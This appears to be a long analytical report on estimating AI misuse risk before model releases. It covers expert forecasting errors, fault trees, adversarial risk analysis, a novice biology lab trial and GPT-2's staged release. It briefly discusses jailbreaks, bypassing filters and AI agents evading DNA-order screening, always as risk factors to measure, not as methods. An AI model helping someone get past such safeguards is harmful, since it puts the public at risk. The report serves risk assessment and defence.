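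Attackers may often be able to use a released model sooner than defenders can. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency can afford and a small hospital can't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In Commey's baseline, everyone can use a released model immediately. When Commey added delays, immediate release with safeguards did better than giving defenders access first only if defenders started using the model sooner than determined attackers did.

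A substitute may also be adequate for some tasks but not others. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent test of cyber skills. Even within cybersecurity, AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on short tasks but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. An attacker could use it to find a flaw but might fail to get through a whole network. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

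A more basic problem is that the values are invented. Commey calls them illustrative and says no available evidence identifies them. The equations can therefore show that a policy would be best under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold.

### Which inputs could be measured

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on the test. For general ability, Raschka puts the best open-weight model about three months behind on 3 December 2026, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. For cybersecurity, AISI estimated four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train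 on private test questions, so the longer lag may be closer to what an attacker would experience.

If determined attackers wait for an open-weight model that arrives after 6.5 months on average, their rate is about 1.8 a year, nearly twice Commey's baseline, and the chance that a one-year head start succeeds falls from 70 to 57 per cent. Attackers who can steal a model or bypass a hosted one's safeguards would need less time, while others would need more to get the new model working. This lag is also little evidence of whether attackers or defenders would find a substitute faster, since defenders can download the same model. The lag applies to a company withholding one of the best closed models, whereas Z.ai would need to know how soon another open-weight model would match its own.

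Developers could measure how quickly defenders deploy protection, but the records so far are poor. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records in September. The company's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Neither figure shows how many users had installed the patches.

Friction can be measured too, by giving defenders realistic incident evidence and recording how often a model refuses and how long they take to find another way. Some people would misuse a model only if it were public and easy to use. The harm they would cause is much harder to estimate before a release, but it changed the ranking more than the attackers' speed did. A developer could watch how earlier open-weight models spread among such people, or give volunteers with ordinary skills a harmless task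 that a model refuses and count how many give up rather than get past the refusal. If well under a third gave up, the default safeguards would probably not be worth their friction at Commey's baseline values.

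## Why a convincing scenario can be wrong

Better measurements make the numbers in a scenario more accurate, but they can't fix wrong or missing steps. Readers may not notice these errors, because a vivid account with a clear chain of causes is persuasive even when it is improbable.

### Detail makes a story more believable and less probable

In one scenario, a novice uses a chatbot to make a toxin. The novice finds a bypass, gets accurate instructions, buys the ingredients, follows the procedure, avoids the police and releases the toxin where it hurts people. If each of these six steps has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a 26 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of 6), so it will probably fail even though every step sounds likely. Adding further detail, such as where the novice buys the ingredients, can only lower the probability.

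People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, which psychologists call a conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. The second average is more than three times as high, although a suspension alone must be at least as probable as a suspension and an invasion together.

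The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the first estimate raises the second. Adding a motive can also raise an estimate. Students read about a businessman under police investigation, and 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the share rose to 50 per cent.

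Expertise gave little protection. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, in 91 per cent of cases they ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, so these rates don't show how often analysts make it in ordinary work.

Writing a scenario can also change what its author believes. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident in a possible outcome after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argues that people temporarily assume the outcome is true in order to explain it, and that this affects how they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and search for more. An analyst who spends a month working out how a filter would drive fraudsters away may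 therefore become more confident in the filter without having learned anything new about fraudsters.

Counting cases reduces conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave it the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made that error, and the share fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. An analyst can start with 1,000 novices and write down how many remain after each step. In the toxin scenario, 800 find a bypass, 640 of them get accurate instructions, and about 260 hurt someone.

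### Many unlikely paths can add up to a likely outcome

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a threat scenario gives the chance of harm by that path only, so a small result does not justify dismissing the danger, as sceptics sometimes do. If there are 50 independent paths to the same harm and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50).

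Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example of the latter is the failure of a careful plan, and a safeguard is also a careful plan. Its developer can explain in one coherent story how it will stop misuse, but it might fail through a stolen account, a translated prompt, a careless contractor or dozens of other routes that each seem unlikely.

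Multiplying the steps' success rates can also mislead when the steps tend to succeed together. Suppose 80 out of 100 attackers are skilled enough to complete all six steps and the other 20 can't complete any. A researcher who tests each step on a new group of attackers will find a success rate of 80 per cent every time and calculate 26 per cent for the whole plan, even though 80 per cent of attackers can complete it.

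Layers of defence can fail together if they share a weakness. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency cooling systems. Engineers meant them to be independent but did not keep their electrical cables apart, and one fire damaged all five. If three filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests independently, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past them all. But if all three miss the same requests, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same examples, one in ten gets through. A developer can check for this by sending the same requests through all the filters and by having the same testers attempt the whole sequence of steps.

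### Missing branches go unnoticed

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version without three of the named branches. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted the failures from those three branches under "all other problems".

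| Who judged the tree | "Other" with the full tree (per cent) | "Other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | "Other" with the shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary people, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Car mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

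People attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see. Among ordinary people who saw the first shortened tree, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, still allowed for less than half of the missing failures. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A scenario with missing branches can therefore lead people to underestimate the total risk and misjudge how much each cause contributes.

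Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations for why people underestimate the causes left out of a fault tree: they fail to think of those causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the tree's author to have listed the important ones. The last would be a particular problem when a developer sends its own scenario to outside reviewers.

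The branches that experts miss often involve people's reactions to a safety measure. Slovic and colleagues cite dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the land they protect. The floods that still come destroy so much more that average yearly losses rise. An analyst of Stable Diffusion 2 who considered only the attackers would have missed the company's decision to loosen its own filter within two weeks.

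Reviewers can reduce the problem by drawing their own tree before they see the developer's. The developer can also check its allowance for "other routes" against past cases. If four of the last ten serious incidents involved a route nobody had listed beforehand, an allowance of 2 per cent is too small.

### Opponents choose after seeing the defence

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism from 28 biological agents with an event tree, a model that follows an attack through successive stages and gives each possible outcome a probability. Experts estimated these probabilities, including those for the terrorists' own decisions. The main objection to the assessment was that attackers, unlike machines that break down, look for another way when one is blocked.

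The National Research Council (2008), which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment and recommended against using it until the department corrected it. The committee objected to treating terrorists' decisions purely as random events, like earthquakes. Terrorists watch what defenders do and adjust, so the probability that they choose a particular attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

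Suppose 70 per cent of fraud attempts use letters written by a chatbot, which cost victims an average of \$1,000 per attempt, and the other 30 per cent use telephone calls with a cloned voice, which cost an average of \$800. The average loss across all attempts is \$940. A filter then makes the letters so much worse that the average loss from them falls to \$100.

| What the analyst assumes about the fraudsters | Average loss with the filter | Reduction (per cent) |
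|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent still use letters | \$310 | 67 |
| All of them switch to calls | \$800 | 15 |

The first row keeps last year's probabilities, and credits the filter with more than four times the benefit that it has in the second.

Ezell and four co-authors defended the use of event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that no single method was likely to be enough for a field as new as terrorism risk analysis, and that probabilistic methods were still useful alongside models of the attackers' decisions. This is reasonable, because a defender can express uncertainty about a deliberate choice as a probability, and the committee itself held that probability theory was suited to the task. But the experts then have to give new probabilities for every defence under consideration. If the analyst compares all the options using one set of probabilities,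 the comparison will favour whichever defence blocks the attackers' current method.

The committee proposed three alternatives. The first was a decision model built with off-the-shelf software. The second had three levels, in which the defender invests in visible protection, the attacker responds to it, and the defender deals with the attack using whatever the investment made available. The third used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, and treated the consequences of an attack as uncertain.

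Standard game theory commonly assumes that both sides know each other's aims and options. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) consider this unrealistic. They also point out that the theory doesn't give a single prediction when a game has several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

Adversarial risk analysis needs less shared knowledge. In the method described in *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), the analyst writes down uncertain beliefs about what the opponent wants, can do and expects, and about how the opponent reasons. The analyst then solves the problem from the opponent's side. Because the beliefs are uncertain, this produces a range of possible actions with a probability for each, and the analyst chooses the defence that does best against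 that range.

In the fraud example, suppose switching from letters to calls adds a cost to each attempt, and the analyst thinks any amount from \$0 to \$1,000 is equally likely. If fraudsters earn what their victims lose, switching is profitable whenever the added cost is below \$700 (800 − 100), which has a probability of 70 per cent. So 49 of every 70 letter writers switch, 21 keep sending poor letters, and the average loss is \$653. The filter reduces losses by about 31 per cent, which is between the two figures in the table.

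This answer depends on a guess about the cost of switching, but the guess is now explicit, and interviewing fraudsters could improve it. The analyst must also decide how calculating to assume the opponents are. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for opponents who reason in different ways, including some who behave randomly. This matters for misuse because the research on displacement found that attackers don't always switch to the most profitable alternative.

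### Old patterns may not survive a new policy

The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists of the time estimated patterns from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these patterns came from people's decisions, which depended in part on the policy in force, so a new policy would change both the decisions and the patterns.

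The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment tended to be lower when prices rose quickly, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. But faster inflation created jobs mainly when people didn't expect it. Once a government raises inflation on purpose, workers and companies come to expect it, wages rise to match, and the extra jobs disappear.

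Records of misuse from before a safeguard can also mislead, because people may change their behaviour in response to it. Suppose a provider without a filter studies 1,000 fraudulent requests and finds that 900 state their purpose openly. A filter that recognises such wording would have blocked 90 per cent of the requests. But the fraudsters wrote plainly because they had no reason not to. If they disguise half of those 900 requests once the filter is running, it will block only 45 per cent of the total.

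Data on substitutes can mislead for the same reason. If few criminals use open-weight models while hosted ones help them freely, they may not have needed open-weight models yet. Their low use therefore doesn't show that they dislike these models or can't operate them.

Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy doesn't change, such as people's aims and the technology available to them, and to work out their behaviour from that. For a filter, this would include what a fraudster can earn, what they can afford to spend and which other tools would work. Evidence from places where a similar safeguard has taken effect also helps, because it includes people's reactions. This makes the reformulation of OxyContin valuable evidence, despite the differences between drug users and fraudsters.

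A trial can provide such evidence too, if fraudsters can't avoid the safeguard being tested. Suppose a provider applies a new filter to a random half of its accounts. Fraudsters with filtered accounts can open new ones until they get one without the filter, so fraud on the filtered accounts may fall almost to zero. It would fall much less if the filter covered every account. Introducing the filter one country at a time would make it harder to avoid, though some people would disguise their location.

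The critique doesn't show how much a pattern will change, and some patterns hardly change. People may not notice a new policy, or may have no good way to respond to it. Since adjusting takes time, old data should be a better guide to a filter's first week than to its first year.

### The author may want a particular answer

An author can reach a preferred conclusion without inventing anything. In the toxin scenario, six steps at 80 per cent each gave 26 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the result is 12 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 53 per cent. Experts could reasonably defend any of these values for a single step, so a reviewer who checks the steps one by one may find nothing to object to. The author can also shift the result through the choice of baseline, the period covered and the range for each input. This may happen without the author realising it, for instance if they recheck only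 the calculations that give an unwelcome result.

Developers face this temptation whenever they judge their own releases. For both gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, the company that wanted to release the model also wrote the main threat scenario, ran most of the tests and made the decision. This arrangement is practical because the developer knows the model best and has the records of how people use it. But a delay hurts the developer, while most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company.

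Other authors have an interest in making the danger look large. A company that sells filters gains from an alarming scenario, and so does a company that wants a competitor's model restricted. A researcher who has warned of a danger for years may be reluctant to conclude that it is small.

One remedy is to write rival scenarios. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who explained one outcome became less biased towards it if they then explained a different one. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Rival scenarios for a filter might be that most fraudsters give up, that most switch to another model, and that a bypass spreads among them.

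But considering rival scenarios can also cause errors. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* reports signs that people who have several good explanations may feel they don't need more data. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when political experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, they judged each future more likely after imagining it. They raised so many of their estimates that the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among open-minded, self-critical experts. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's book about his twenty-year study, notes that these experts were otherwise the better forecasters.

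Adding up the probabilities exposes this error. If an analyst gives the three filter scenarios 60, 50 and 40 per cent, and only one of them can come true, the total of 150 per cent is impossible. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 40, 33 and 27 per cent. These estimates are consistent but may still be wrong, and they leave no probability for a fourth scenario that nobody has written.

Outside reviewers can catch some of what an author misses or prefers not to see. SaferAI's reviewer objected to all three probabilities that the team had secretly falsified. But a reviewer can only judge what the developer discloses, and a developer that chooses and pays its reviewers can avoid strict ones. The experiment with the mechanics also suggests that a specialist reviewing somebody else's list may not notice what is missing from it.

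Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result. Anthropic's estimate that a universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in five to ten is one example. The most useful predictions are those that differ between rival scenarios. If a filter makes fraudsters give up, banks should see fewer scams written by AI. If fraudsters move to another model instead, the provider will find less fraud on its own service, but banks will see as many of these scams as before. A developer could record both predictions before the release, along with the date it will check them.

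### How well the remedies have done in tests

The best results come from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training course of under an hour that taught volunteers to avoid common errors of judgement. Over four years, the course improved the accuracy of their geopolitical forecasts by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

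In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes two kinds of training in the project. One taught probabilistic reasoning, and the other taught people to develop scenarios by questioning their assumptions, identifying what drives events, considering the best and worst cases, and making sure the probabilities added up to 100 per cent. Collins calls the training's success a rare exception, since there is little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

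Intelligence agencies also teach more elaborate methods, called structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations in a table, mark whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned this technique with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent, even though the technique forces people to consider alternatives and so ought to help with several of the errors in this section.

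Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across analysts, helped much more, reducing the average error by 61 per cent. The task was artificial and had a known answer, and a single experiment can't settle whether the technique helps on real cases. Even so, a developer has good reason to collect several independent estimates, correct their totals and average them before paying for a more complicated procedure.

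Averaging estimates removes only the errors that differ between people. If every estimator has read the same scenario and none of them notices that it is missing a branch, averaging their estimates will not correct the omission. Estimators should therefore work from the facts about the model and the safeguard, and read the developer's scenario only after recording their own figures.

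## How expert judgements have compared with results

Most of the numbers in a misuse scenario are judgements, including SaferAI's estimates of how AI changes cyberattacks. Researchers have rarely been able to compare such judgements with results. The best opportunities have come from biology, where forecasters gave numerical estimates for several steps in the causal chain from an AI model to an epidemic, and a laboratory trial then measured one of those steps.

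### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates assuming that AI had gained certain abilities. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

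| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in the year (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25 |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4 |

The estimates in the second and third rows seem inconsistent. A good score on a written test is only indirect evidence that a model can help anyone make a virus, yet the experts found it slightly more alarming than a world in which half of non-experts can make one. They may have taken the score as a sign that AI could also help skilled scientists with something worse than influenza. The difference is also small, given how rough the estimates are.

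Evidence on one of the assumptions arrived almost at once. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a yearly risk of about 1.5 per cent. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters and experts later that year, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The two groups had different mixes of specialists, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused \$1 trillion in damage, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Still, the second group evidently did not think that a model passing the test had raised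 the risk fivefold, as the first group had predicted. Analysts who ask experts what the risk would be if a model passed a test should repeat the question after a model has passed it.

### The untested forecast about safeguards

The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is the survey result most relevant to release decisions, but nobody has tested it. It also combines the effects of several measures, because the experts assumed that the most advanced models had to be closed, that developers had protected them against jailbreaks, and that the major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

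In this forecast, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk and the package removes 0.85 points. A developer can't tell from this how much its own filter would achieve. If DNA screening alone halved the risk, including the risk from people who never use AI, it would bring 1.25 per cent down to about 0.63, and the measures on AI models would account for only the remaining 0.23 points of the reduction. If screening did almost nothing, the measures on models would account for nearly all of the 0.85 points.

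The measures could also weaken each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on a test of evading DNA-order screening. If so, one jailbreak could help an attacker get past both the model's checks and the supplier's. The requirement for closed models is even less realistic, since developers already publish open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

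### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They ran the trial for Active Site, a research nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

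Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself and is safe to study. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

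| Task | Internet only (per cent) | With AI (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78 | 82 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished all the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculate that the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. They had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with AI and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

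The partial results look better for AI. Its users got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make a dramatic difference to novices, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

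The 5.2 per cent is not the chance that a novice with AI could make a biological weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the DNA work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. A real attacker would have to do without this help, but could work for more than 156 hours.

### How the forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 respondents to predict the trial's results before anyone outside the trial knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the respondents' median predictions for the three core tasks with the actual results.

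| Group | Internet only (per cent) | With AI (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between the other groups | between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77 | 12 | 27 |
| Result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

If 27 per cent of the AI group had finished, about 21 people would have done so instead of four. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the sample was small, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for preferring superforecasters to virologists.

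The ranking also depends on which part of the prediction matters, and a misuse scenario depends more on the uplift from AI than on either success rate alone. The whole group's median forecasts imply that AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate, or multiply it by about 2.3. The trial's figures allow for a gain of roughly six points at most, which contradicts the 15-point forecast, but they can't rule out a multiplier of 2.3. The virologists did best on the multiplier, because their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that the rate would double.

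Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the results and gave new estimates of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although they write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent overall, and from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best.

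A small change is reasonable even for someone surprised by the result, because the outbreak could start with a laboratory accident or a trained scientist, and the trial studied neither. The respondents' answers to a hypothetical question fit this view. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise only to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, a fivefold uplift.

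The respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6 to 7.5 per cent, a difference of little more than one person in a group of 77. The respondents agreed this closely even though their forecasts for the original trial had been badly wrong. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so imitation may partly explain the agreement.

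### Why AI did not help more

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. However, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, and this does not support it.

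Another explanation is that the advice was bad. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, describes models that quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see how much this mattered. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection. A computer can work out which pieces are right from the sequences alone.

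In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong pieces, and four more used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which put the success rate at 21 per cent and made poor manual skill seem to be the main obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory.

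If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method, and had done as well as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. It still changes what can be inferred from the trial about the future, because manual skill improves slowly, while the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in 2025 and handle badly worded questions better.

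### Trials since then

Anyone using the 5.2 per cent figure in a scenario about a model released today needs newer evidence, but little of it comes from laboratories. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the 2025 trial for its account of novices' laboratory work and called the evidence on such work mixed. Researchers were still reanalysing that trial in November.

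Studies that need only a computer are easier to run and have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and programming tasks, again with models from around mid-2025. Novices with AI answered over 17 per cent correctly, while those with only the internet answered about 5 per cent correctly. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.5. AI made no clear difference to one set of long written answers on virology.

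On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times. Experts without AI averaged 22 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices beat the experts but scored only about half as high as the models, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A model's own score can therefore overstate the uplift it gives novices, even before laboratory work is considered.

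AI companies also run planning trials before they release a model. Anthropic ran two for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological attack. Biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available marks with the model and 37 per cent with the internet alone, although flaws kept even their best plans from being fully workable. This suggests real uplift for trained people, whom the Active Site trial left out, but only in planning on paper, where AI has always looked most useful.

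Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new models. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost \$1.9 million. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of its researchers helped to run the trial. Four leading models came out during the trial. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests done before each release can be trusted. It acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which excludes open-weight releases.

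### GPT-2 and the misuse that nobody saw

Developers have also predicted misuse and then watched for it. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people might use the model for fake news, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It published the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people in public forums discussing how to misuse the model, but they appeared to know little about the technology, and the discussion had died down by May. Some steps in OpenAI's scenario had still proved sound. The full model could write convincing falsehoods, and readers in a survey by Cornell University researchers gave its text a credibility score of almost 7 out of 10.

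There are several possible reasons, and they point to different decisions about the next model.

| Possible reason | What it would mean for the next release |
|---|---|
| Spammers and propagandists could already write or copy text cheaply | A much better or cheaper model could still do harm |
| People misused GPT-2 without anyone noticing | A quiet period is no reason to release more |
| Holding back the larger versions prevented misuse | Staged release works and is worth repeating |
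| Criminals had not yet learned to use the model | The developer should watch for longer |

OpenAI's monitoring couldn't distinguish between these. A government agency running a propaganda campaign would not discuss it in a public forum. Scanning the internet for text by GPT-2 would not have been reliable either, because OpenAI's own detector was right only about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million came from GPT-2 and the detector made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of text. It would catch 950 of them but also flag 49,950 posts by people, so only about one flagged post in 50 would be from GPT-2.

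One experiment showed that such text could easily go unnoticed. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a version of GPT-2 to write about 1,000 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in Idaho. He submitted them to a government website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Weiss told the officials and withdrew the comments.

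The third reason in the table is also hard to assess, because two students had published their replica of the full model by August. Anyone determined to misuse the replica could have done so from then on, though few people may have known about it or been able to run it.

People did use later models for some of the misuse that OpenAI had feared, such as the false job applications described in its 2025 threat report. Its warning may therefore have been right about language models in general but too early for GPT-2. OpenAI gave no dates, quantities or probabilities in the warning, so supporters and critics of the staged release could both claim that events had proved them right.

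### Which judgements can be scored

Experts in these cases erred in both directions. They thought AI would take at least five more years to match top virologists on a test, when it was about to do so. They then overestimated how many novices would complete laboratory work with its help. An analyst therefore can't correct expert estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction. Raising every estimate of risk after the surprise about o3 would have made predictions of the trial's results even worse.

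The judgements that could be checked each concerned a single link, such as whether a model would match the virologists or whether a novice would produce the virus, and each had a clear answer within months. A developer that records predictions before a release can choose links of this kind, for example by predicting how many days a published bypass will keep working.

An estimate for the whole scenario is hard to check against results when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. The first estimate implies a 97 per cent chance of ten years without an epidemic, and the second an 86 per cent chance. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 such years before the record was ten times as likely under the first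 estimate as under the second. An epidemic next year would favour the second estimate by a factor of five, although both experts had considered it unlikely.

The forecast that safeguards and DNA screening would reduce the risk to 0.4 per cent is even harder to score. It applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus and if governments and companies adopt the whole package. Even then, no one could observe what would have happened without the package.
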